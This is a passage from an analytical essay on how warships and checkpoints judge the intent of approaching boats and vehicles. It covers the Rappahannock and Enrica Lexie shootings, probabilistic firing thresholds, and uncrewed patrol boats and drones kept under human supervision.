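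Some of the USS Cole's crew thought they would have been in trouble for shooting. SOFREP's *21 Years Ago the USS Cole Is Attacked in Yemen* quotes Petty Officer John Washak, whose superior ordered him to turn his machine gun away from a second approaching boat moments after the explosion. Washak understood the rule as "no shooting unless we're shot at". SOFREP says the rules changed a year later to let sailors fire on boats that ignored calls to turn away. But the written rules had allowed commanders to act on hostile intent since at least 1987, so the bigger change was probably in what sailors expected their officers to support.

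Officials told Military Times (2013) that protection against attack advanced more than any other area in the decade after the bombing. Attacks continued in 2004, when a dhow exploded in the northern Gulf and killed three men from the patrol ship USS *Firebolt*. The National's *US Navy sailors used appropriate force in shooting off Dubai* also lists attacks on the tankers *Limburg* in 2002 and *M Star* in 2010. Counting the bombing, that makes four attacks in ten years, in waters where fishing boats pass large ships every day. Very few of those boats were attackers, but a crew that missed one could lose the ship.

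### The Rappahannock

On the afternoon of 16 July 2012, the US Navy refuelling ship *Rappahannock* was about ten miles off the port of Jebel Ali, near Dubai. A 50-foot boat with three outboard motors approached it at more than 28 knots. The ship's security team fired on the boat with a .50-calibre machine gun, killing one Indian fisherman and wounding three others. Schuler (2012) reported in *U.S. Navy to Deal With Fishermen Shooting Fallout* that US naval intelligence had warned ships in nearby waters earlier that month of an increased risk of attack.

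The Navy's first statement, U.S. Central Command's *USNS Rappahannock Fires after Vessel ignores warnings* (2012), said the crew had "repeatedly attempted" to warn the boat away. Schuler understood that these attempts included radio calls. But the military, quoted by Newsday, described the boat as having no communications gear, so nobody aboard could have heard a radio call. In the inquiry it published in April 2013, the Navy named only two kinds of warning, a laser device and warning shots, and said the boat's speed and the short distances had left no time for others.

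A survivor told India's ambassador that there had been no warning at all. The survivor may be honest and the Navy may still be right that its sailors gave warnings, because the fishermen may not have noticed them. A laser is much harder to notice in afternoon sun than at night, and three outboard motors can drown out gunfire. The Hindu reports that four of the men were in the cabin, where they could easily have missed both warnings.

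The inquiry found that the boat's speed, apparent collision course and failure to respond made it reasonable to infer hostile intent. Dubai's police chief disagreed, saying the boat had been on its proper course and calling the shooting a "clear misjudgment". The Navy investigated without help from the Emirates, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. Navy clears sailors in deadly Dubai shooting* (2013), so its findings may rely heavily on the ship's account. The inquiry also found that a gunner had opened fire moments before the order to do so, and accepted this as self-defence.

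The Navy paid the dead man's family 500,000 rupees. It also helped the Emirati authorities distribute flyers in Arabic, Urdu, Tamil, Hindi and Malayalam, telling boat crews to keep away from naval ships and heed lasers, flares and warning shots. The flyers addressed the possibility that many local fishermen did not know what a naval warning looked like, which the finding on hostile intent leaves out.

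### The Enrica Lexie

Five months earlier, on 15 February 2012, the Italian tanker *Enrica Lexie* was sailing about 20 nautical miles off Kerala, in south-west India, with six Italian marines aboard to guard against pirates. A small craft appeared on the radar 2.8 nautical miles to starboard. It was the *St. Antony*, a fishing boat less than 14 metres long. Both sides' accounts appear in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The "Enrica Lexie" Incident* (2020), the tribunal's award in the dispute between Italy and India.

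The marines said they flashed a searchlight and held up their weapons when the boat was 800 metres away. At 500 metres, two of them fired four rounds each. At 300 metres, one of them fired four more, and at 80 to 100 metres both fired another four each. The boat turned away about 30 metres from the tanker. Italy maintained that all 20 rounds were warning shots. India replied that only nine were tracers, whose path a shooter can see, so the marines could not have known where every bullet went.

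Nine of the eleven men on the *St. Antony* were asleep or had just lain down. The bullets killed the two who were awake, Valentine Jelastine at the helm and Ajeesh Pinku. They were the only men who could have seen the searchlight, so no survivor could say whether they had noticed it.

The boat's owner, Captain Fredy, had handed over the helm minutes before the firing woke him. He told police that day that there had been no alarm or warning shot. In an affidavit two months later he described horns, a siren, flashing lights and firing in the air, but at the 2019 hearing he returned to his first account. He is a poor witness on whether warnings were given, and in every version he was lying down when the first ones would have come.

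The tanker's senior captain, Carlo Noviello, said the ship had called the boat on the emergency radio channel. Fredy said he had left his radio on at high volume. An Italian Navy inquiry under Admiral Alessandro Piroli found that nobody had tried the emergency channel. This finding is more believable than Noviello's account because Piroli was otherwise sympathetic to the marines and called their tactical decisions "quick, effective and appropriate".

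The witnesses also disagreed about weapons. Sergeant Salvatore Girone, one of the two marines who fired, said that through binoculars at 300 metres he saw at least two men with rifles slung over their shoulders. By his own account, he saw the rifles only after he and his colleague had fired at 500 metres. The tanker's master emailed soon after the incident that the security team had seen six armed people. The tanker crew members whose statements India cited, including both captains, told Indian investigators they had seen no weapons, ladders or hooks. Italy objected that they gave these statements 16 to 18 months after the event and in suspiciously similar words.

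Noviello found it suspicious that the boat had tyres hanging along its sides so far from land, as if for coming alongside another vessel, and that he could see no nets. The marines were most worried by its steady course towards the tanker. However, because the vessels were crossing and the *St. Antony* was on the tanker's starboard side, the international collision regulations required the tanker to keep clear and the *St. Antony* to hold its course and speed. Piroli found that the tanker had neither given way nor used its higher speed to move off, although its second officer had steered two degrees away. According to India, the crew had watched the boat through binoculars for at least 20 minutes before anyone fired.

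India's investigators accused the marines of murder, while Italy claimed they were immune from Indian courts. LiveLaw's *Enrica Lexie Case* (2020) reports that in May 2020 the tribunal ruled three to two that the marines were immune and unanimously that India was entitled to compensation. The tribunal found that Italy had violated India's freedom of navigation because the shooting had forced the *St. Antony* off its intended course. That finding did not depend on whether the marines had good reason to fear pirates. Warning shots are meant to make a boat change course, so by the same reasoning, a shot that hit nobody might also have been a violation.

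### From hail to lethal fire

Navies differ in the details of escalation of force, but the usual order is hail, horn, light, manoeuvre, warning shots, disabling fire and lethal fire.

A hail is a radio call or a shout asking a boat's crew to identify themselves and telling them to keep away. It is harmless and can start several miles out, but the fishermen may have no radio or may not speak the language. They may also not realise that the call is meant for them, which may have happened to the pilot of Iran Air Flight 655.

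The horn needs no radio or shared language. Bernard Miranda, who commanded an international anti-piracy force, writes in RSIS's *Warning at Sea* (2017) that many ships now also use acoustic devices, which aim sound at a boat from much farther away. A fisherman may hear nothing over the noise of an engine. If he hears a horn, he may mistake it for an ordinary collision signal and hold his course because he has the right of way.

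Warning signals that use light include searchlights, lasers and signal flares. Miranda thinks smoke and flares are hard to miss, which is probably true for a helmsman who is awake and looking ahead. But he may misunderstand the signal. Red flares are a distress signal at sea, so a fisherman might come closer to help. A laser can also dazzle the helmsman and make it harder for him to steer away.

The ship can then manoeuvre, by turning away or speeding up. This gives the crew more time and unusually good evidence, because an attacker has to follow the ship and a fisherman on his way home has no reason to. A slow ship, or one in a narrow channel, may not be able to do this. Manoeuvring has to start early. The *Enrica Lexie*'s master said that by the time the boat was close, a turn either way risked a collision. Some navies have deliberately bumped other ships, as two Soviet warships did to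 American ones in 1988, but Miranda says this is rare and risks damaging the ship that does it.

Warning shots are meant to show that the ship will use force and to make clear whom it is addressing. But a helmsman looking elsewhere may miss the small splashes that bullets make in the water. If he does realise that someone is shooting, he and his crew may take cover and leave nobody steering. On the *St. Antony*, Fredy's first order was to lie down. To the ship, a boat that keeps coming straight on under fire looks like an attacker's. Warning shots can also hit people. Miranda notes that when the Indonesian navy fired them at a Chinese fishing boat in 2016, they reportedly injured a fisherman on another boat nearby.

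Disabling fire targets the engine, but outboard motors sit at the stern, so when a boat approaches head-on, the people aboard are between the gun and the motors. An Army case file from Iraq, summarised in the ACLU's *Documents received from the Department of the Army*, describes a similar danger on land. A soldier signalled to a driver with his arms, fired into the air, then fired into the car's grille. The car stopped, and the patrol moved on without checking it. Another patrol later found the driver dead from a bullet wound to the head.

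Lethal fire is meant to stop the boat, and it yields no useful evidence about intent. If it kills the helmsman, the boat may keep coming, which the gunners may take as a sign of determination. Even accurate fire may not stop a boat at once. The *Rappahannock*'s gunners reportedly opened fire at about 100 yards, but the Navy's inquiry estimated that the boat got within 25 yards.

### How many warnings fit

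A boat at 40 knots covers 20.6 metres a second. The table shows how long a boat takes to reach a stationary ship at 40 knots, at 28 knots (the reported speed of the *Rappahannock* boat) and at 10 knots (the highest speed India gave for the *St. Antony*).

| Distance left | At 10 knots | At 28 knots | At 40 knots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 metres | 3 min 14 s | 69 s | 49 s |
| 500 metres | 97 s | 35 s | 24 s |
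| 300 metres | 58 s | 21 s | 15 s |
| 100 yards | 18 s | 6 s | 4.4 s |

Suppose a crew needs ten seconds to give a warning and five more to see whether the boat reacts, and wants to start lethal fire no later than 200 metres out. If they first challenge the boat at 1,000 metres and it is doing 40 knots, they have 39 seconds, which is enough for two warnings. If it is doing 10 knots, they have time for ten.

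The *Rappahannock*'s crew were close to the fast end of this range. According to Newsday, the warnings started when the boat was about 900 yards away and the firing when it was about 100 yards away. A boat at 28 knots covers those 800 yards in 51 seconds, so the Navy's explanation that there was no time for more than two kinds of warning is plausible. The marines on the *Enrica Lexie* had much longer and still shot two fishermen, so extra time helps only if someone uses it to call the boat properly or steer out of its way.

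A crew that challenges boats at 2,000 metres instead of 1,000 has twice as much time but must cover four times as much sea. In a crowded strait, it would challenge far more harmless boats, and fishermen who hear warnings every day may stop paying attention to them.

### Silence as evidence

The likelihood-ratio method used earlier for Patriot's alarms also shows how much a boat's failure to respond is worth. Attackers will usually ignore a warning. A harmless boat responds only if its crew notice the warning, understand it, and are able and willing to do what it asks. If n is the chance that they notice, u the chance that they understand once they have noticed, and c the chance that they comply once they have understood, the likelihood ratio of silence is

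$$\frac{P(\text{no response} \mid \text{attacker})}{1 - n\,u\,c}$$

The table uses invented figures and assumes that 95% of attackers ignore the warning.

| Situation | Notice | Understand | Comply | Harmless boats that don't respond | Likelihood ratio of silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert crew who know the signals | 99% | 99% | 99% | 3% | 32 |
| Average crew in good conditions | 90% | 90% | 90% | 27% | 3.5 |
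| One tired man at the helm, unfamiliar signal | 50% | 70% | 80% | 72% | 1.3 |

In the last row, silence is almost no evidence of an attack, because nearly three-quarters of harmless boats don't respond either. If one approach in 1,000 is an attack, a silent boat in that row has about a 0.1% chance of being an attacker, hardly more than before the warning. Even in the first row, the chance is only about 3%. In the middle row, a crew is 90% likely to get through each stage but will still fail to respond more than a quarter of the time, because the small chances of failure add up.

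Like the Patriot radars, warnings can fail together. A helmsman who has fallen asleep, for example, will miss both the hail and the horn. Another warning helps most when it could work where the earlier ones failed, such as a loud noise after a radio call to a boat that may have no radio.

A crew learns more when a boat responds to a warning than when it doesn't. In the last row, 28% of harmless boats turn away but only 5% of attackers do, so turning away lowers the odds that a boat is an attacker by a factor of 5.6. A poor warning can therefore help the crew identify some harmless boats, though they learn very little about the boats that don't turn away. This works only if attackers don't learn to turn away briefly and come back.

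The two shootings in 2012 probably belong in the lower half of the table. The inquiry into the *Rappahannock* shooting nevertheless counted the boat's failure to respond, along with its speed and course, as grounds for inferring hostile intent. The speed was evidence for that inference, but a fishing boat with three outboards is also likely to travel fast when heading home.

### Checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan

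Soldiers at road checkpoints and in convoys follow much the same steps with approaching cars, and there are far more records of the results. Truthout's *Hundreds of Civilians Gunned Down at Checkpoints* draws on the Iraq war logs, a leaked set of US military field reports. It reports 832 deaths in checkpoint and convoy incidents, including Iraqi soldiers and police. Over the same period, 120 insurgents died in checkpoint incidents, so at most about one in seven of the dead was an insurgent. The soldiers who wrote the reports had some reason to record a dead driver as an insurgent, so the true share may be lower.

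The logs record 22 civilian deaths in 2004 and nearly 300 in 2005. Better record-keeping may explain part of that rise. In March 2006, US officials told Stars and Stripes that they could not give a total for the previous three years because nobody had tracked such incidents (*US seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints*, 2006).

Soldiers at checkpoints in Iraq often killed drivers who had done something ordinary. Thomas Gregory studied 154 declassified incident reports and found that soldiers had interpreted driving too fast or drifting into the wrong lane as hostile intent, according to Peace Science Digest's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints Even More Dangerous for Civilians in Iraq*. The digest reports that an average of one civilian a day was killed at checkpoints in 2006 and 2007. Inkstick's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints More Dangerous*, which covers the same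 research, gives that average for civilians killed or injured, which is more consistent with the military's own figures.

Those figures appeared in a briefing document that Macdonald (2006) reported on for Reuters. In 2005, such incidents killed an average of seven Iraqi civilians a week. After orders to improve checkpoint procedures, the number fell to four a week in January 2006 and one a week by June. In one week that June, soldiers recorded about 50 incidents but only one injury. A fall of that size in half a year is hard to explain without the new procedures, although the military compiled the numbers itself and other things in Iraq changed during those months.

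Human Rights Watch (2005) reports that a senior officer had already named signs and barriers that slow vehicles among the lessons of the war in 2003. A barrier slows even a driver who misses the sign, which gives soldiers more time. Yet a later military inquiry into a checkpoint shooting found that the unit involved had never been trained in the proper procedures and was using informal ones passed from one unit to the next.

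Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Checkpoint Iraq* defends the soldiers. It says they were supposed to use obstacles, flares, warning shots and shots at the engine before using lethal force, and that car bombs caused 30% of their casualties, so each added step increased their risk. This is a fair objection to judging checkpoints only by the number of people shot there, which leaves out bombers turned back by warnings and soldiers who died because someone waited too long.

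In Afghanistan, American and NATO troops at checkpoints and in convoys killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 between the summer of 2009 and March 2010, and none of them proved to be a danger (Oppel, 2010, *Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints*). General Stanley McChrystal, the commander there, said that to his knowledge none of the vehicles in which troops had hurt someone had contained a suicide bomb or weapons, and that many had held families. He added that he was not criticising the soldiers, who had to decide very quickly in unclear situations (Talking Points Memo, *Candor*). Because none of the 110 casualties was a real threat, ignoring warnings was very weak evidence of an attack on those roads.

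As Oppel's headline indicates, tighter rules had not stopped the deaths. A stricter rule about when to fire can make soldiers wait longer, but it does not help a driver who has missed the signal. Signs and barriers on the road do help, but they have no exact equivalent at sea. The nearest is an escort boat that meets an approaching craft well away from the ship. After the *Rappahannock* shooting, the Fifth Fleet expanded its escorts for ships heading into port. An escort that meets a 28-knot boat one nautical mile from the ship gives everyone about two minutes to sort out a misunderstanding.

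## Machines that test intent, and a rule for acting in doubt

An escort boat that meets unidentified vessels a mile out does not need a crew. Without one, it can approach as closely and wait as long as necessary without endangering anyone on its own side. In 2018, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental research for the US military, proposed something similar for city streets in a programme called Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA).

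### Provoking a reaction

URSA's drones were meant to provoke a reaction and use it as evidence. Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018) gives DARPA's example. A fixed sensor near an overseas base detects someone crossing an intersection towards the base, away from the usual footpaths. A drone flies over and plays a loudspeaker warning, and the person runs into a building. Later someone comes out of a different door. URSA confirms it is the same person, and a second drone finds them heading for the restricted area again. It sets off a flash-bang at a safe distance to get their attention and plays a sterner warning. A third drone flies in front of them and shines an eye-safe laser dot on them, but they keep walking in the same direction with the same gait. URSA then alerts a human supervisor, with a summary of the warnings and the person's reactions.

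In Nextgov/FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019), Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, who ran the programme, compared it to a checkpoint. When a van approaches at 55 miles per hour, soldiers have about 15 seconds to work out whether it is full of explosives or children. They put out a stop sign, then perhaps fire a flare or a warning shot. Each of these is a "probe". Root said a driver who ignores one or even several is not necessarily a target, but eventually the soldiers conclude, "You've failed a number of tests here."

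The software would act alone while suspicion was low and bring in a person as suspicion rose, according to Defense One's *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019). Paul Scharre, who advised the programme on ethics, told the magazine that he was comfortable with machines presenting facts but less so with machines making judgements. Facts and judgements are hard to separate in DARPA's example. An unchanged gait is a fact, but the software has already judged that this person was worth following and that the same person came out of the second door. If the match is wrong, the software attributes someone else's ignored warnings to a bystander, much as another aircraft's descent may have been attributed to Flight 655 because of a reused track number.

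Root acknowledged that people's reactions could easily mislead. People might be deaf, or unable to hear over street noise, or have a good reason to be outside. He noted that innocent suspects are often the angry ones, and that someone having a bad day might throw a rock at a drone. "We could absolutely make the situation worse," he said. One of the messages he suggested a drone could give was to go to the nearest building, so the person in DARPA's example who ran indoors may have been following that instruction.

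People's reactions also depend on the drone. *Human-Centric Aware UAV Trajectory Planning in Search and Rescue Missions* (2024) reports that people were more likely to run away the faster a drone approached them, and less likely to run from a dog-shaped drone, whatever its speed. A likelihood ratio measured with one drone at one speed may therefore be wrong for a different drone or speed.

DARPA planned 36 months of work in two phases, though Root said at the start, "I'm not convinced that it's going to work." The agency gave four contractors a combined $22.6 million for an 18-month first phase ending in demonstrations, after which about two of them would continue. Field testing was due in fiscal 2021.

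DARPA does not appear to have published results from any trial. Its *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy* (URSA) describes only the programme's aims and states that humans would make the final decision on whether to escalate. DARPA's *Integrating ELSI* (2024), a podcast episode about ethics in its programmes, describes URSA in the past tense. There are no public figures for how often bystanders and attackers each ignore such a drone, and the value of the idea depends on those two numbers. Daniels and Williams, writing from inside URSA's ethics team, said in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* (2020) that research was lacking on how reliably image-recognition software reads certain kinds of human behaviour.

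### Uncrewed boats on patrol

Singapore already uses uncrewed boats to challenge vessels. They began operational patrols in January 2025, according to the defence ministry (MINDEF) page *The Republic of Singapore Navy’s Unmanned Surface Vessels Progressively Operationalised*. The boats are 16.9 metres long and carry a siren, a searchlight, a long-range acoustic device, a laser dazzler and a 12.7 mm gun. They patrol waters that more than 1,000 vessels cross each day.

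Software steers the boats and avoids collisions, but people challenge other vessels. According to *Navy’s unmanned vessels patrolling S’pore waters* (Tham, 2025), one operator ashore sets the course while a team leader controls the loudspeaker, the dazzler and the gun, which can fire warning shots or shoot to hit. These are the usual steps for escalating force, but the crew is out of danger. The published test results (12 million simulated kilometres without a collision, and over 1,000 hours at sea without human intervention) measure navigation, not how well two people watching a camera feed can tell a smuggler from a fisherman.

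The United States has mostly used its drone boats for surveillance. A military spokesman told Al-Monitor (2026) that one type, the GARC, had logged over 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles on patrol during the war with Iran. In August 2026 the US Navy extended its use of Saildrone's uncrewed vessels against drug traffickers (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy, Saildrone to use unmanned systems in expanded counternarcotics role*). In one Caribbean operation, drones followed the smugglers and Navy forces intercepted them (TechRadar, *US Navy's drone boats tracked an $81 million cocaine shipment*). The Navy wants its larger uncrewed vessels to have a more visible role (Seck, 2026, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*).

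### A threshold for firing

Whoever or whatever is watching, at some point the evidence has to lead to a decision. Suppose that a vessel must either fire on a contact or hold fire, and that the contact is a threat with probability p. Let H be the harm of shooting a harmless contact and L the harm of wrongly holding fire against an attacker, both in expected deaths. Firing does harm if the contact is harmless, so its expected harm is (1 − p)H. Holding does harm if the contact is a threat, so its expected harm is pL. Firing is the less harmful choice when

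$$(1-p)H < pL, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{H}{H+L}$$

If five fishermen would die in a wrongful shooting (H = 5) and 20 sailors in a successful attack (L = 20), the threshold is 5/25, or 0.2. The vessel should fire once the odds of a threat exceed 1 to 4. If one approaching boat in 1,000 is an attacker, reaching those odds takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 250.

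L has to be the expected loss, not the number of people aboard. With H = 5, setting L to the 17 deaths on the *Cole* gives a threshold of 23%. A captain who instead set L to a destroyer's whole crew of about 300 would get a threshold of 1.6%. A single alarm from the hypothetical sensor in the section on Patriot, which is right about 1.9% of the time, would then be enough to justify firing.

The rule also assumes that firing always stops the attacker. If firing works only half the time, it saves half of L on average, and the threshold rises to 5/15, or 33%. A crew with an unreliable gun should therefore want more evidence before firing, though they might be tempted to fire sooner.

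If nobody is at risk on the machine's side, L, counted in lives, is zero and the threshold is H/H, or 1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rule never permits the machine to fire.

### When probing or asking a person is worth the delay

A vessel can also probe, by warning the contact or moving closer, and then fire if the contact ignores it and hold if the contact turns away. Let a be the chance that an attacker ignores the probe and b the chance that a harmless boat does. Let δ be the amount by which the delay raises an attacker's chance of getting through when the vessel does fire. The expected harm of probing is

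$$(1-p)\,b\,H + p\,(1-a)\,L + p\,a\,\delta\,L$$

These terms cover harmless boats that ignore the probe, attackers that turn away and strike later, and attackers that get through because of the delay. The three values of b in the table come from the invented warning examples in the section on the 2012 shootings, while a, H and L stay at 95%, 5 and 20. The last two columns assume a 30% chance that the contact is a threat. With that chance, firing at once leads to 3.5 expected deaths and holding fire leads to 6.

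| Harmless boats that ignore the probe | Range of p in which the probe can change the decision | Expected deaths if the delay costs nothing | Largest δ at which probing still beats firing at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 0.8% to 83% | 0.4 | 54 percentage points |
| 27% | 7% to 78% | 1.2 | 40 percentage points |
| 72% | 16% to 58% | 2.8 | 12 percentage points |

Outside the range in the second column, the vessel would do the same thing however the boat responded. A base rate of one attacker in 1,000 falls below all three ranges, so at that rate the vessel should hold fire even if a boat ignores the clearest warning. Root wanted drones to have some suspicion of people before probing them, and not to "terrorize" those who had given no cause for it. The arithmetic supports him, since setting off a flash-bang or dazzling a helmsman does real harm and a single probe of an ordinary boat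 rarely gains anything.

The last column is the best argument for using uncrewed boats. If a ship gives the warnings itself at 1,000 metres, each second spent warning leaves it less time to shoot. An uncrewed boat can give them two nautical miles out, where a 28-knot contact still needs more than four minutes to reach the ship, so δ is close to zero and even a poor probe is worth trying.

The same formula applies when a person makes the decision, where a is the chance that the person orders fire on an attacker and b is the chance that they order fire on a harmless boat. If the person is right 90% of the time about each, expected deaths at p = 30% fall from 3.5 to about 0.95, and the review is worthwhile unless the delay adds more than 47 percentage points to an attacker's chance of getting through. But a person who sees only the software's label and approves every recommendation is worse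 than no reviewer, because they only add the delay.

Daniels and Williams write that, because of the legal rule of doubt, a system that is unsure of someone's status must check with its operator before doing something that could cause disproportionate harm. They argue that designers have to allow time for this check from the start. During a thirty-second review, a boat approaching at 40 knots comes about 620 metres closer. The checks also add to operators' workload. If software in Singapore's waters referred 5% of a day's 1,000 vessels to a person, and each case took five minutes, the reviews would take more than four hours, and some cases would arrive at the same time.

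Devitt proposes this kind of division for an autonomous drone. The drone would act on probabilities when the risk is low, such as when navigating or classifying what its camera sees. Before using lethal force, it would need to meet the stricter standard of knowledge, with appropriate human input. A boat built this way could send a warning based on evidence too weak to justify firing.

### Arkin's case for a machine that can wait

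The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that armed machines could eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. He argues partly that machines may have better sensors and do not panic or take revenge. His argument about self-preservation is the relevant one here.

It begins with the premise that soldiers often shoot when in doubt because waiting could get them killed. The checkpoint shootings in Iraq fit this premise well, but other cases in earlier sections don't fit it at all. The planners who apparently relied on old intelligence at Minab were in no danger, and neither was the pilot whose Harpoon hit the *Jagvivek*, so removing fear would prevent only some misidentifications.

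Arkin then argues that a machine has no life to lose, so a commander can accept its destruction. In that case L is zero, but only if no one is relying on the machine for protection.

He infers from this that the machine can hold fire, move closer and wait until the contact's intent is clear. An uncrewed boat could always go in close with a searchlight, as Fölkersam did at the Dogger Bank. But waiting does not always produce evidence in time. A suicide boat may look like a fishing boat until it explodes and destroys the machine. As long as no one else is nearby, losing the machine is still better than shooting five fishermen.

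Arkin concludes that armed machines could therefore be more careful than soldiers. But the premises support sending an unarmed machine at least as well, because if nobody is at risk, the threshold for firing is 1 and the machine doesn't need a gun for self-defence. Arkin is mainly thinking of war, where the gun is for attacking enemy combatants. An enemy who is left alone may kill someone tomorrow, which is a reason to fire, but it also means that the machine can no longer wait without putting people at risk.

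Arkin designed a software check called the ethical governor to enforce this restraint. When another part of the software proposes a lethal action, the governor checks it against constraints that programmers have written from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It allows the action only if at least one constraint requires it and none forbids it. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, objects that this "bottleneck" takes time in combat, could block legitimate attacks and cannot learn. The first two objections mostly apply to any safeguard. The inability to learn may be an advantage, because nobody could test the constraints in advance if the software rewrote them during a battle.

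A bigger weakness is that the governor depends on the labels it receives. On the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, the governor would have received a report of an incoming anti-radiation missile. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to shoot down such missiles, so the governor would have had no basis for blocking the launch.

### Escorts and opponents who count on restraint

According to a naval analyst quoted by Janes, cruise missiles, drones and fast boats attacked US destroyers that were helping merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. An uncrewed escort on such a mission would be protecting the people on those ships. If a successful attack would kill 20 of them, L is again 20 and the threshold returns to 20%, however little the escort itself is worth.

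The escort can still wait for stronger evidence than the ship can before firing. Suppose the ship's own guns would stop nine out of ten attackers that got past the escort. If the escort wrongly held fire, that would then result in two expected deaths instead of 20, so its threshold for firing would be 5/7, or 71%. It could also move into the attacker's path and take the explosion. But the ship's crew would have to judge every doubtful boat that the escort let through, and they would have less time to do it.

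An enemy can also exploit a machine that is known to hold fire. Around 1 September 2022, the Iranian frigate *Jamaran*, the ship involved in the *Konarak* accident, seized two unarmed American Saildrones in the Red Sea. According to Seapower, the drones had been taking unclassified photographs, and Iran had tried to seize a similar vessel in the Gulf two days before. The US Navy intercepted the frigate and had both drones back the next day. Nobody was hurt, which would have been much less likely if the drones had been armed and opened fire.

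That episode supports restraint, but an opponent who loses nothing by attempting a seizure will probably try again. The threshold rule doesn't account for this because it treats each encounter as if it were the only one. Adding the losses from later seizures to L would lower the threshold, but it is very hard to estimate how many seizures one shooting would deter. It is usually better to make a seizure difficult without killing anyone, for example by having the boat speed away, erase its data and call a crewed ship.

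Some ways of being cautious are easier to exploit than others. The Center for Public Integrity describes a West Point ethics class in which cadets programmed small robotic tanks to pop balloons representing enemy fighters and spare those representing civilians. Some cadets had their tanks turn 180 degrees away from any civilian, which gave up the chance to attack the enemy. An opponent who knew this rule could drive the tank away by keeping a civilian nearby. A machine that held fire but stayed in place would keep watching and be harder to drive away.

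### What an empty ship is worth

Counting only lives gives the craft no value, which no navy would accept. But even if a government valued a $10 million craft at one life, the threshold with five fishermen at risk would be 5/6, or 83%. To lower the threshold to 20%, it would have to value the craft at 20 lives.

In June 2019, after Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said the 150 deaths he had been told to expect were not proportionate to the loss of a drone. Although he was deciding on retaliation rather than defence, he was making much the same comparison. Capture can be worse than destruction if the craft carries weapons or encryption keys that an enemy could later use to kill people. Those deaths belong in L, and they are a reason to carry as few such weapons and keys as possible.

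The arithmetic changes again when the other craft is also uncrewed. *The first USV duel* (Cazalet, 2026) describes an engagement between a Ukrainian and a Russian uncrewed boat in the Black Sea. If nobody is aboard either boat or depends on either, H and L are both zero in lives, and the formula gives no answer. The decision then depends on what the boats are worth and how sure each side is that the other boat is empty. A 10% chance that four people are aboard makes H equal to 0.4.

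### Whether an uncrewed ship may defend itself

An uncrewed boat's right to fire is mainly a peacetime question, and the law on it is unsettled. The question hardly arises in an armed conflict, because an enemy vessel is a lawful target by status. An uncrewed boat has no life to defend, so it lacks a sailor's personal right of self-defence. Any right to fire has to come from the state that owns the boat, through the commander responsible for it.

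One legal question is whether such a craft is a warship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to have, among other things, a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. Lawyers disagree about whether operators ashore can count as that crew. Warship status affects matters such as immunity and the right to conduct a blockade. But a state can object to the theft of its craft either way, and the craft's status doesn't determine when it may shoot.

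It is harder to say whether killing people to keep a piece of equipment is necessary and proportionate. US rules for military guards allow deadly force to protect property only in limited cases, including assets vital to national security and inherently dangerous items such as weapons. By analogy, an armed boat might qualify, while a Saildrone with a camera probably would not. An approach is also weaker evidence of hostile intent when the vessel approached is uncrewed. Fishermen have little reason to come alongside a destroyer, but they might well go to look at a strange boat with nobody on it.

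### Trading lives by formula

The most serious objection is that the law does not let a crew kill people who are probably innocent because more people might otherwise die. In the invented example from the section on Patriot, two independent alarms flagged 90 attackers and 250 harmless boats, so each flagged boat had about a 27% chance of being an attacker. Because that is above the 20% threshold, under the formula the crew should fire on all of them, killing 1,250 fishermen to save 1,800 sailors.

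A court is unlikely to accept this. The law weighs civilian deaths against military advantage only when the deaths are incidental to an attack on a military target, and here the fishermen would be the target. A crew acting in self-defence must reasonably believe that an attack is imminent, and a 27% probability does not amount to that belief. Michael Schmitt's view that tolerable doubt varies with the stakes gives the formula some support, but he also rules out guesswork.

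With the same numbers, the formula would require 90% certainty only if it counted each fisherman's life as equal to 36 sailors' lives. Lawyers do not reason this way, which suggests that the legal standard is not an implicit version of this calculation.

The formula is more defensible as an extra condition. A vessel would fire only if the person responsible honestly and reasonably believed that the contact was a threat and the probability also exceeded H/(H + L). A large crew could then never lower the legal standard. An empty boat would have to hold fire even when its operator was fairly sure that someone was about to steal it.

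Programmers will need some figure in any case. URSA's contractors "just want a number", Root said. DARPA's later ASIMOV programme aims to lay the groundwork for a benchmark that would measure how well autonomous systems follow military values, though Klausutis, who is involved in it, concedes that "quantifying ethics is even harder" than ethics. A captain who has never written down a threshold still acts on one, and writing it down at least lets lawyers and officers argue about it before anyone is in danger. But a fault in an autonomous weapon could spread further than a captain's bad judgement, which affects one ship. Devitt points out that such a fault could be repeated in hundreds or thousands of copies.

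## USS Gettysburg, 2024: identifying aircraft in the middle of a missile attack

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The two airmen in the first jet ejected and survived. One cause was a software problem that the *Gettysburg* shared with other American warships.

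The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation report a year later. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) says the 152-page report calls the accident entirely avoidable.

### A cruiser new to its own group

The *Gettysburg* commanded air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s strike group, which had come to the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen that was attacking ships. But the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports. A shortage of refuelling ships had already cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A member of the strike group's staff told investigators that they had rushed through a list of drills and never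 had time to try a different approach.

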